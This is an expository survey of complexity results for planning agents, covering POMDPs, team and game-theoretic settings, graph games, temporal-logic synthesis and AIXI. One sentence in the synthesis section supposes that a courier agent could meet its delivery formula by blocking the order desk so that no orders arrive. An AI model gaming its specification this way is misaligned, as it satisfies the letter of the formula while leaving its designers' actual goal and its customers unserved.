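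A probabilistic automaton becomes a POMDP when its letters serve as actions and every observation is the same. An extra action, "stop", leads to the goal from accepting states and to a dead end from all others. The agent learns nothing from its observations, so its plan is a string of letters, and its probability of reaching the goal is the probability that the automaton accepts that string. A program that could decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above the threshold could also decide whether the automaton accepts some string with probability above it, which is undecidable.

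| Quantity to maximise | Can the agent exceed a given threshold? | Approximating the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ever reaching a goal | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Total reward without discounting | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Long-run average reward | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Discounted total reward | Undecidable | Computable |

Discounting makes approximation possible because, as in sparse sampling, a program can ignore rewards beyond a certain number of steps. By planning over longer and longer horizons, the program eventually determines whether the optimal value is above or below a threshold, unless the two are equal. If they are equal, it never stops, and no program can recognise every instance of equality.

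Saona Urmeneta (2025) explains in *Robustness of Solutions in Game Theory* that, in the long-run average case, an agent needs only finite memory to come as close as it likes to the optimal value. But no program can compute from the POMDP how much memory is enough. If one could, a planner could approximate the optimal value by searching through all policies with that much memory, but no program can approximate that value for every POMDP.

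### Limiting the agent's memory

One way to reduce the computation needed for planning is to consider only policies with little memory. The smallest class is memoryless policies, which depend only on the latest observation. Finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard, and it may perform much worse than the optimal policy with unrestricted memory. In the tiger problem, a memoryless agent that opens doors after single reports loses an average of 6.5 units of reward per door, so its best policy is to listen forever and lose 1 per step. An agent that can count to two gains 1.08 per step.

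A finite controller gives the agent a fixed number of memory states, called nodes. Each node specifies an action, and the observation that follows determines the next node. The policy of waiting for a lead of two needs only five nodes, three for listening and two for opening a door. An agent using this controller never has to compute a belief. A controller is also easy to evaluate, since solving a system of linear equations gives its value for each combination of node and hidden state.

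The hard part is choosing the controller. Kaelbling and colleagues note that no bound on its optimal size is known in advance. The tiger problem needs a controller with eleven nodes instead of five when observations are 65 per cent accurate. In some POMDPs with only two states, the optimal policy requires a count that can grow without limit, so no finite controller is optimal.

### Observations that reveal enough

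In the construction for 3-SAT, the agent learns nothing about the hidden condition, so more informative sensors might avoid the difficulty. Golowich and colleagues use a condition called γ-observability, where γ is now a measure of sensor quality and not a discount factor. It requires that, for any two beliefs *b* and *b′*,

Σ |Pr(*o* | *b*) − Pr(*o* | *b′*)| ≥ γ Σ |*b*(*s*) − *b′*(*s*)|,

where the first sum runs over observations and the second over states. Beliefs that differ substantially must lead to different predictions about the next observation. Listening for the tiger meets this condition with γ = 0.7. For example, beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9 that the tiger is on the left predict a "left" report with probabilities 0.5 and 0.78, and the difference of 0.28 is 0.7 × 0.4.

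The condition restricts only the sensors, which a designer can often improve, and not the effects of actions. Golowich and colleagues proved that an agent in such a POMDP can forget its distant past with little loss. Suppose two agents start with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9 that the tiger is on the left. Once both have heard three more "left" reports than "right" ones, their beliefs are 0.995 and 0.999, so their starting beliefs hardly matter. In general, a planner can assume that all states were equally likely a certain number of steps ago and update this belief using only the actions and observations since then. The expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps remembered.

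The planner then needs a value only for each possible recent history. For S states, A actions, O observations and H steps, it finds a policy within ε of the optimal value in time

H(OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

where C is a constant. For fixed γ, this is quasipolynomial, meaning that the exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input's length. If *n* = 1,000, then *n* to the power log₂ *n* is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. The result is mainly theoretical, because the proof guarantees only a very slow rate of forgetting. At γ = 0.7, its bound takes about three trillion steps to halve.

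Observability also fails whenever there are fewer observations than states. Suppose a building has ten rooms, two in each of five colours, and a robot's sensor detects only colour. Two rooms of the same colour produce identical observations, so γ is zero, even though a robot that guesses between the two is right half the time.

Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) showed in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that such guesses are enough. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation is right with probability at least ρ in every state. In the building, ρ = ½, so the chance that ten guesses in a row are wrong is 1 in 1,024. If the robot knew when it last guessed correctly, it could work out its belief from its actions and observations since then. It does not know this, but it can keep a probability for each possible time within a short window.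 For any fixed ρ, this again gives a quasipolynomial algorithm for approximate planning.

Decodability is strictly weaker than observability, so the new result covers more POMDPs. Decodability is also easier to check, because a linear program finds the largest possible ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the largest γ is NP-hard. Guessing the state at random always achieves ρ = 1/S, where S is the number of states, so the assumption is useful only if ρ stays well above 1/S as S grows.

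### Lower bounds that have lost their support

Golowich and colleagues also gave two lower bounds that assume the exponential time hypothesis. Under the first, planning in observable POMDPs requires quasipolynomial time. Under the second, planning takes time exponential in some power of the input's length if observability is weak, meaning only that any two individual states produce clearly different observations. The hypothesis is false, as Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, so neither bound now has a valid proof. Dobson and colleagues applied the first bound to decodable POMDPs, and that extension has lost its support too.

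A polynomial-time planner for observable POMDPs may therefore exist, but finding one would still be a major advance. The construction behind the first bound turns a 3-SAT formula with *n* variables into a POMDP whose size grows roughly like 2 to a multiple of √*n*, so a polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT in about that many steps. That is much faster than necessary to refute the hypothesis, which only requires an algorithm that beats every exponential rate.

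More of the second result still holds under weak observability. Its construction represents each hidden condition by two states that send opposite sets of signals. If the two states are equally likely at every step, the signals are uniformly random and carry no information about the condition. The POMDP has polynomial size, and with *m* conditions its optimal value is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 − 1/*m* if not. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time planner can reliably distinguish these cases, so accurate planning remains intractable.

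## Teams, opponents and agents built from a specification

A POMDP has one agent that receives every observation. When several agents share an environment, each observes only part of what happens, and they may have different goals.

### Teams with a shared reward

A decentralised POMDP describes a team whose members all receive the same reward. At each step every agent chooses an action, and the combination of actions determines the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own observation. An agent's policy gives an action for every sequence of its observations, and the planner looks for policies, one for each agent, that maximise the team's expected total reward. The agents can agree on their policies in advance, but afterwards they can communicate only if the model includes actions for it.

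Suppose two robots are carrying a parcel and must enter the left or the right corridor. One corridor is clear and the other is blocked, and each is equally likely to be the clear one. Each robot has a private sensor that identifies the clear corridor correctly 85 per cent of the time, and the sensors err independently. The team gains 10 if both robots enter the clear corridor, gains nothing if both enter the blocked one, and loses 20 if they split up and drop the parcel.

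| Policy | Both in clear corridor | Both in blocked corridor | Split up | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own sensor | 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 0.255 | 2.1 |
| Both always go left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| They share readings and decide together | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 8.5 |

If the robots cannot communicate, they do best to ignore their sensors, although either sensor would be valuable to a single robot.

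The example also shows why teams are harder to plan for. A robot's best action after a "left" reading depends on what its partner would do after each reading the partner might have had. The planner therefore has to choose the actions for all histories together, whereas a single agent can choose its action after one history without considering the others. In the tiger problem with four steps left, a single agent has about 14 million policy trees, but two agents, each with the same actions and observations as the single agent, have about 206 trillion pairs of trees.

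Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for two such agents is NEXPTIME-complete if the number of steps is at most the length of the input. The problem is in NEXPTIME because a pair of policies, written out as tables, is a certificate of exponential length. To show that it is as hard as any problem in the class, they encoded the problem of covering a floor 2ⁿ tiles wide with matching tiles. Each agent receives a random position on the floor, one binary digit at a time, and answers with a type of tile. The answers must be the same if the positions are the same, and the tiles must match if the positions are neighbours. Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can be certain of success only if both answer from one correct tiling of the whole floor.

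A polynomial-length list of states cannot record both positions, so the agents have to repeat their positions digit by digit at the end. As they do, the environment compares the two positions and checks one digit of each against a copy it stored secretly.

Optimal planning for a team is NEXPTIME-hard, and P differs from NEXPTIME, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, even if P = NP. For a single agent with the same number of steps, planning is only PSPACE-complete. Zinovi Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that approximate planning for teams is also NEXPTIME-hard, so accepting a slightly worse policy does not help in general.

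If communication is free and complete, the team can act as a single agent, and its planning problem becomes an ordinary POMDP. Planning is also easier if each agent has its own part of the state, sees that part completely and cannot affect the others' parts. Only the reward then links the agents, and each agent's policy needs just one action for each of its own states at each time step. Claudia Goldman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in 2004 that this case is NP-complete.

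### Nash equilibrium

When agents have different goals, how good one agent's policy is depends on what the others do. A game lists the players, the actions available to each, and every player's payoff for each combination of actions. A strategy may choose actions at random. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy.

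Suppose the courier can take the corridor for a payoff of 10 or the lift for a payoff of 6, while a thief waits at one of them. The courier gets nothing if it meets the thief, who wants the courier's payoff to be as low as possible. In equilibrium, the thief waits in the corridor with probability 5/8, which makes both routes worth 3.75 to the courier (10 × 3/8 and 6 × 5/8). The courier takes the corridor with probability only 3/8, even though it is the more valuable route, because this makes both routes equally good places for the thief to wait.

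Games like this, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are called zero-sum. Linear programming finds an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time, or in strongly polynomial time with the algorithm of November 2026.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium. Deciding whether one exists is therefore trivial, so NP-completeness, which applies to yes-or-no questions, is the wrong measure of how hard it is to find one. But more specific questions can be NP-complete. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved this in 1989 for the question of whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a certain payoff.

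Theorists classify the problem of finding any equilibrium using the class PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. Its standard problem has a graph of 2ⁿ nodes, each with at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out, and a short program that computes the arrows at any given node. One node has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find another node with exactly one arrow. Such a node must exist because a walk along the arrows from the first node can never revisit a node, so it must end. But the walk may pass through exponentially many nodes first, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to this one.

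Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with three or more players, and in 2006 Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players. With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, so the task is to approximate them. Discounted stochastic games are MDPs with several players, each with their own reward. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) reports that finding approximate equilibria of these games is also in PPAD if strategies depend only on the current state.

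### Whether rational agents play equilibria

Economists often predict that rational agents will play a Nash equilibrium, but if P and PPAD differ, as most theorists believe, no realistic process reaches one quickly in every game. If reasoning, bargaining or trial and error always led agents to an equilibrium quickly, a computer could simulate the process and find equilibria in polynomial time, which would put all of PPAD in P.

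This argument is weaker than one based on NP-completeness, because PPAD problems could be solvable in polynomial time even if P ≠ NP. It also concerns only the worst case, so people could still reach equilibrium in the games they actually play, many of which have a simple structure or a long history.

Another objection to the prediction does not depend on complexity. Players usually know their own payoffs but not those of others, so each must adjust its strategy without that information. Proofs show that such adjustment cannot always converge to a Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this result among the points where the analogy between games and reinforcement learning fails.

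Learning can reach equilibria that are weaker than a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow door and a signal light picks one at random to go first. If neither gains by disobeying the light after seeing it, they are in a correlated equilibrium, which a linear program can find in polynomial time. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player decides whether to obey before it sees the light, so it has fewer ways to gain by deviating. When players learn by no-regret methods, which do nearly as well in the long run as the best single action in hindsight, their average play over time approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Garrido-Merchán notes that people often credit these methods with reaching correlated equilibria, which is a stronger property. Coarse correlated equilibria can include actions that are always worse than some alternative.

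Approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small fixed amount by switching strategies, are easier to find. In a two-player game with *n* actions each, some approximate equilibrium has each player choosing at random from a list of about log *n* actions, with repeats allowed. A program can try all such lists in quasipolynomial time. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that this running time is roughly the best possible, assuming that PPAD problems take almost exponential time. These problems are no harder than solving 3-SAT formulas of similar size, so the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis makes this assumption much less plausible.

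### Games on graphs

Many games go on indefinitely, with players who take turns and see everything. Mean-payoff games, which Dorfman and Zwick (2026) study in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, are a simple case. Two players move a token forever along the arrows of a finite graph. Each position belongs to one player, who chooses the next arrow, and each arrow carries a number. One player wants the long-run average of these numbers to be high, and the other wants it to be low.

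Suppose the courier earns 3 per step in the east wing. It can cross to the west wing for a reward of 10, but a hostile lift controller then decides at each step whether to send it back for a reward of 0 or keep it there at 2 per step. The controller keeps it there forever, which gives the courier a long-run average of 2. Always sending it back would let the courier alternate between 10 and 0, for an average of 5. The one reward of 10 doesn't affect the long-run average, so the courier should stay in the east wing, where it averages 3.

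Three related games matter for rational agents:

- In a parity game, each position has a whole number, and one player wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even.
- In a simple stochastic game, which Anne Condon studied in 1992, a coin toss chooses the arrow at some positions. One player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it.
- In a stochastic mean-payoff game, chance also moves at some positions, but the players compete over the long-run average. An MDP with an average reward is a game of this kind with only one player.

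In all these games, each player has an optimal strategy that always chooses the same arrow at a given position. This puts the question of who wins, or whether the value is at least some threshold, in both NP and coNP. The certificate for either answer is a strategy for the player it favours, and a program can check it in polynomial time by computing the opponent's best reply. A problem in both classes can be NP-complete only if NP equals coNP, which is unlikely. But for decades nobody found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these games, and in October 2026 Dorfman and Zwick still described the problem for mean-payoff games as a major open question.

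In *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, Zwick and Paterson gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the payoffs on the arrows, and so exponential in their number of digits. Every parity game translates into a mean-payoff game, but the algorithm does not solve the translated games quickly, because their payoffs can be exponentially large even though they have few enough digits to write down. In a graph of *n* positions, the translation replaces the number *p* with a payoff of (−*n*)ᵖ. A cycle whose highest number *p* is even then has a positive total, because even *n* − 1 payoffs of −*n*ᵖ⁻¹ cannot cancel *n*ᵖ.

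### The results of autumn 2026

The values of a stochastic game satisfy a version of the Bellman equation, with a maximum at one player's positions, a minimum at the other's and an average at positions where the next move is random. Value iteration also works for these games but, as with MDPs, it can take exponentially many rounds. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) reports that Feodorov and Haslebacher found the first deterministic subexponential method earlier that year.

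In October, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) reduced the time to quasipolynomial. The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the solution and has one dimension per position. In each round, it works out which of the two opposite faces in each dimension it can safely move inwards by an eighth of the cube's width. Most of the computation goes into choosing the faces. The method solves simple stochastic games exactly and, through known translations, stochastic mean-payoff and parity games. OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for these games at about the same time.

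In November, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) proved that these games can be solved in N^(O(2ᵏ)) arithmetic operations, where *N* is the total number of positions and arrows and *k* is the number of positions where chance moves. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs. When *k* = 0 it is polynomial, which settles the question about mean-payoff games that Dorfman and Zwick had called open. Parity games can be translated into mean-payoff games, so they can be solved in polynomial time too.

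For games without chance, the algorithm keeps a strategy for each player and computes the payoff that each strategy guarantees. The true value lies between the two guarantees. Each round at least halves the largest gap between them, and the possible gaps fall into polynomially many size ranges, so polynomially many rounds are enough. The algorithm replaces a position where chance moves with an end point of unknown value, then finds that value using the method for games with one fewer such position. Repeating this substitution doubles the exponent with each chance position. At *k* = 10 the exponent is a multiple of 1,024, so the result is practical only for games with very little randomness.

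| Game | Best known time before autumn 2026 | Time proved by Soleymani and Farina or Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Quasipolynomial | Polynomial |
| Mean-payoff without chance | Subexponential, using randomness | Polynomial |
| Stochastic mean-payoff with a fixed number of chance positions | Polynomial in the size of the numbers | Polynomial |
| Simple stochastic, or stochastic mean-payoff with any number of chance positions | Subexponential | Quasipolynomial |

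Kalai lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games, which would also improve the last row and put all these games in P. His list links to papers on the Hirsch conjecture and linear programming but not to one on this algorithm. For the general case, Lu and colleagues cite a quasipolynomial algorithm by OpenAI that finds all positions whose value is at least zero.

Knowing the value of every position is not enough to play well in a mean-payoff game. Suppose the courier can also idle in the east wing for a payoff of 0. Working and idling both lead back to a position worth 3, so the courier cannot choose between them by comparing values. Comparing payoffs is enough here, but the comparison is less obvious on longer cycles. Dorfman and Zwick proved that finding optimal strategies from the values is as hard as solving the game, up to polynomial factors, even if one player's optimal strategy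 is also known. In a discounted game, by contrast, optimal strategies can be computed from the values in linear time.

When both players move at once, a nearly optimal strategy may need probabilities so small that writing them down takes exponentially many digits, as Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*. They nevertheless proved that a program can use a short certificate to check the game's value to any chosen accuracy. Comparing the value exactly with a threshold appears harder. It is at least as hard as deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number, where repeated squaring can produce numbers with exponentially many digits.

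### The agent design problem

An environment can also be the opponent. In 2000 Michael Wooldridge posed the agent design problem, which is to decide whether some agent can carry out a given task in a given environment, whatever the environment does. He considered two kinds of task. In an achievement task, every possible run must reach one of a set of good states, such as a parcel having been delivered. In a maintenance task, no run may ever reach one of a set of bad states, such as a flat battery.

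The environment may respond to the current state alone or to the whole history, in which case the input includes a program that computes its response. The complexity is the same for both kinds of task:

| The next state depends on | One possible result per action | Several possible results |
|---|---|---|
| The current state and action | In P | P-complete |
| The whole history, in runs of polynomial length | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
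| The whole history, in runs of any length | Undecidable | Undecidable |

If only the current state matters, a program can solve a maintenance task by discarding the bad states, then repeatedly discarding any state where every action might lead to a discarded one. From any state that remains, the agent can stay safe forever. This method is the counterpart of working backwards from a goal.

The problem is harder when the environment's responses can depend on the agent's earlier actions. The agent's actions can then set the variables of a 3-SAT formula. If actions have several possible results, the environment can set some of the variables, which raises the complexity to PSPACE. If a run can be any length, the environment can simulate any program and reach a good state only if the program halts.

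### Synthesis from temporal logic

Most practical specifications combine achievement and maintenance. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses them with operators such as □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually" and ○ for "at the next step". In temporal synthesis, the environment controls some variables and the agent controls the rest. The task is to find an agent function that makes a given formula true on every infinite run, or to determine that none exists.

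Suppose that at each step an order may arrive, after which the courier decides whether to make a delivery. A customer wants every order to lead to a delivery at the next step, but the courier must recharge after each delivery and so cannot deliver twice in a row:

□(order → ○deliver) ∧ □¬(deliver ∧ ○deliver).

No agent can guarantee this, because orders may arrive at two steps in a row. The formula is satisfiable, since it is true on a run without any orders, but the courier does not control the orders. The designer can either assume that orders never arrive at consecutive steps or relax the deadline to

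□(order → ◇deliver) ∧ □¬(deliver ∧ ○deliver).

The courier can now succeed by delivering whenever an order is outstanding and it did not deliver at the previous step. A synthesis program would find this rule by solving a parity game whose positions record whether an order is outstanding and whether the courier has just delivered. A position has the number 2 if no order is outstanding and 1 otherwise. Delivering twice in a row traps the courier forever in a position with the number 1. If orders arrive at every step, the courier alternates between delivering and recharging. The highest number that occurs infinitely often is then 2, an even number, so the courier wins.

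A specification covers only what its author wrote down. If the courier can block the order desk, for example, it could satisfy the relaxed formula by preventing any order from arriving.

In general, a synthesis program turns the formula into an automaton that reads the run, then solves a parity game on the automaton's states. This automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the formula. For example, an agent might have to read a long sequence of *n*-digit binary codes and then indicate whether the last one had appeared before. A formula of length polynomial in *n* can express this requirement, but the agent must remember which of the 2ⁿ possible codes it has seen. With five digits, there are 32 possible codes and more than four billion sets of codes that the agent must tell apart.

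Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time, or 2EXPTIME. A polynomial algorithm for parity games cannot change this, because the game built from the LTL formula can be doubly exponentially large.

Robots often have tasks that end, and designers can specify these in LTL on finite runs. The automaton is then an ordinary one that accepts or rejects a finite string, and the agent only has to steer it into an accepting state. A program can work out how by searching backwards from the accepting states. This avoids the most complicated step of synthesis on infinite runs, but Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi proved in 2015 that synthesis on finite runs is still 2EXPTIME-complete.

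Restricting the formulas helps more. In a fragment called GR(1), a specification requires the agent to do certain things infinitely often if the environment does certain other things infinitely often, and it can include simple rules for each step. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar gave a synthesis algorithm for GR(1) that runs in time polynomial in the number of states, though that number can be exponential in the number of variables. The relaxed courier specification fits this fragment because "every order is eventually delivered" means that the courier infinitely often has no outstanding order.

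### Checking agents alone and in equilibrium

Checking a given agent program against a specification is easier than finding a program that satisfies it. The program and its environment together form a graph of possible runs, which the checker searches for a run that violates the specification. For a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), this problem is PSPACE-complete, and the search takes time proportional to the size of the graph and exponential in the length n of the formula. Finding a program can take time doubly exponential in n. For a formula of length ten, 2ⁿ is about a thousand, whereas 2 to the power 2ⁿ has more than 300 digits.

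Ordinary model checking covers every possible run, including runs that agents with their own goals would not choose. Wooldridge, Julian Gutierrez and colleagues developed rational verification, which checks whether a formula holds in at least one Nash equilibrium, or in all of them.

Suppose two couriers share a narrow door, and each wants to pass through it again and again. At each step, a courier passes if it pushes and the other waits, but if both push, neither passes. In one equilibrium, they take turns and both achieve their goals. In another, both push forever and neither ever passes. Neither courier can do better by changing only its own behavior, because it can't pass while the other is pushing. The statement "both couriers pass again and again" therefore holds in some equilibria but not all. A designer who wants it to hold in all of them must change the rules, for example by installing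 a signal that physically stops one courier at a time.

To check whether a property holds in some equilibrium, a program considers each set of agents that might achieve their goals. For every agent outside the set, it solves a graph game in which all the others cooperate to stop that agent. It then looks for a run that has the property and achieves the goals of the agents in the set, and from which no other agent can achieve its goal by deviating at any point. With LTL goals, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, even if the input lists every state. Gutierrez and colleagues later showed that if the goals and the property are in GR(1), the problem can be solved with polynomial memory in several settings, and in polynomial time in some of them.

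## AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computation

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent called AIXI. Unlike every planner covered so far, AIXI starts without a model of its environment. It extends a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter programs. Hutter added actions and rewards to define precisely what an ideal agent would do with unlimited computation. He notes that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial but would not solve driving, because nobody has defined that problem mathematically.

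### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, AIXI performs an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*. A possible environment is a program *q* that reads actions and outputs percepts. At step *k*, AIXI takes the action *a*ₖ that attains the first maximum in

max over *a*ₖ, Σ over *e*ₖ, …, max over *a*ₘ, Σ over *e*ₘ of [(*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*))].

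The last sum runs over every program *q* that outputs the percepts *e*₁, …, *e*ₘ when given the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ, and ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits.

The weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) is AIXI's prior, and it halves with each additional bit of program length. Programs that contradict the history drop out of the sum, while the rest keep their weights. If a 10-bit program and a 15-bit program both fit the history, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, so the shorter one counts 32 times as much. If no other program fits, their probabilities are 32/33 and 1/33. Random environments need no separate treatment, because a program can contain a list of coin-toss results, and a mixture of such programs behaves like a random environment.

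The formula has a maximum for each action, because the agent chooses its actions, and a sum for each percept, because the environment determines the percepts. Suppose the courier has only ever taken the lift, which gives a reward of 0.5 per trip. Door 7 gives a reward of 0 per trip under the 10-bit program and 1 under the 15-bit program. After trying the door once, the courier can use the better route from then on. With 10 trips left, the expected total reward is 10/33 + (32/33) × 4.5 ≈ 4.7 for trying the door and 5 for staying with the lift. With 100 trips left, it is about 51 for trying the door and 50 for the lift. AIXI therefore explores without a special rule for it, but in this example only if more than 32 trips remain.

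The horizon *m* is the last step whose reward counts. Hutter considers it the only significant arbitrary choice in the model, but an agent with an unlimited horizon can end up with no reward at all. Suppose that after working *s* days in a row an agent may take *s*² days of holiday, and that only holidays pay a reward. An agent with 110 days does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. The longer it has, the longer it should work first, so an agent with no final day postpones its holiday forever. Discounting future rewards avoids this, but most discounts also introduce an arbitrary time scale.

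### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same prior to measure intelligence, which they define informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can do only one thing. A simple program that records which actions have paid off after each observation scores higher.

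Legg and Hutter derived the measure from Hutter's earlier ranking of agents, which he based on AIXI's equations. AIXI has the highest possible score because it is defined to maximise that score, so its score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent. No program can compute K, so the score can only be estimated. Legg and Hutter present the measure as a definition of intelligence, not a practical test.

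The measure also does not account for how much an agent computes. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes comparing the performance that systems reach with each amount of computation, a quantity called grasp. The comparison must also fix how much outside information each system gets. For example, a program that finds a 20-bit password by trial may need about a million attempts, but given the first ten bits, it needs at most 1,024.

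### Degrees of incomputability

No program can compute AIXI's actions. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *On the Computability of AIXI* with an argument similar to the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, one could write an environment that simulates the program, gives zero reward as long as the agent acts as the simulation predicts, and gives the maximum reward forever once the agent deviates. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight *w* in AIXI's prior. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so in this environment it eventually expects future reward worth less than *w*, on a scale where the maximum reward forever is worth 1. Deviating would be worth at least *w*, so AIXI would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

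Some incomputable problems are harder than others. A problem is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. The halting problem is limit-computable, because a program can guess "runs forever" and change its guess if the computation stops. One level up are the problems a program could solve by such guessing if it also had an oracle that answered every halting question. Leike and Hutter located AIXI in this hierarchy:

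| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within a fixed margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | At most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original definition | At most two levels above | At most one level above |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, revised definition | At most one level above | Limit-computable |

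Exact optimality is harder because two actions may be equally good, and no program can always recognise a tie, as with thresholds in discounted POMDPs. An agent that accepts a small loss can pick either action once their values are close enough.

The original definition also counts rewards only in futures that go on forever, even though some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts. Given a choice between a large reward before the environment ends and a tiny reward in an environment that continues, an agent using this definition takes the tiny one. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward the agent receives, which corrects this choice and lowers AIXI's level of incomputability. They argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research. This requirement is weak because it doesn't limit how long an algorithm's guesses take to settle.

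### AIXItl

Hutter also constructed a computable agent, AIXItl, which competes with all programs that have at most *l* bits and take at most *t* steps of computation per action. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward.

1. Before it first acts, AIXItl checks every string up to a chosen length to see whether it is a proof that some candidate never overestimates its expected reward under AIXI's prior. It keeps the candidates with such a proof.
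2. At each step, it runs all of these candidates for up to *t* steps of computation.
3. It performs the action of the candidate with the highest estimate.

There are about 2ˡ candidate programs, so each action takes on the order of 2ˡ × *t* steps. If *l* is 100 bits (about twelve characters of text) and *t* is 1,000, a machine that performs a billion steps a second needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ years per action. The initial search takes on the order of *p*² × 2ᵖ steps for proofs of *p* bits, and Hutter expects the proofs to be much longer than the programs.

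AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any candidate with a short enough proof. This guarantee covers provable estimates, not the rewards themselves, so AIXItl does not favor a program that acts well but cannot justify its actions with a high estimate. AIXItl may also switch programs halfway through a task, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's chess game. The construction shows that a computable agent can have such a guarantee, but it does not help in building one.

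### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on its language or, formally, on the universal Turing machine that runs it. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length lets one universal machine run another's programs. Solomonoff's predictor therefore makes at most a constant number of additional errors under a different machine when the data follow a computable pattern.

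AIXI has no such protection. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow a chosen computable policy, such as always taking the lift. They add an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever after any deviation. If this environment has weight 0.5 and the usual mixture has weight 0.005, the agent assigns the punishing environment a probability of 0.5/0.505, or about 99 per cent. With values between 0 and 1, deviating is then worth less than 0.01, so AIXI takes the lift as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because both hypotheses predict the same percepts until it deviates.

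Another of their priors, for agents with a finite lifetime, scrambles the agent's actions so that they have no effect on its expected percepts, which makes every policy optimal. Universal intelligence also depends on the machine, and on some machines an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible.

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would justify dismissing these ones as unnatural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the stable distribution he needed does not exist. Another option is to require short translators to and from a trusted machine, but someone must still choose the trusted machine. This requirement might not exclude dogmatic priors either, since in the lift example the bad machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter conclude that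 AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of machine. Their contrived machines show that any proof of AIXI's success needs an assumption about the machine, but not that AIXI would fail with an ordinary programming language.

### Weak guarantees

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the comparison covers all computable environments. If a rival ever acts differently from a given policy, there is an environment in which both reach that point, after which the given policy is rewarded forever and the rival never is.

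Hutter had already described a limit on stronger guarantees. In one environment, a first action of 0 leads to reward 1 forever and a first action of 1 leads to reward 0 forever. In a second environment, the results are reversed. Any agent that does not know which environment it is in, not just AIXI, risks losing all future reward with its first action. Bayesian agents can do much better when mistakes are always reversible. If an agent considers only MDPs in which it can always get back to every state, and its effective horizon keeps growing, its performance approaches the optimum.

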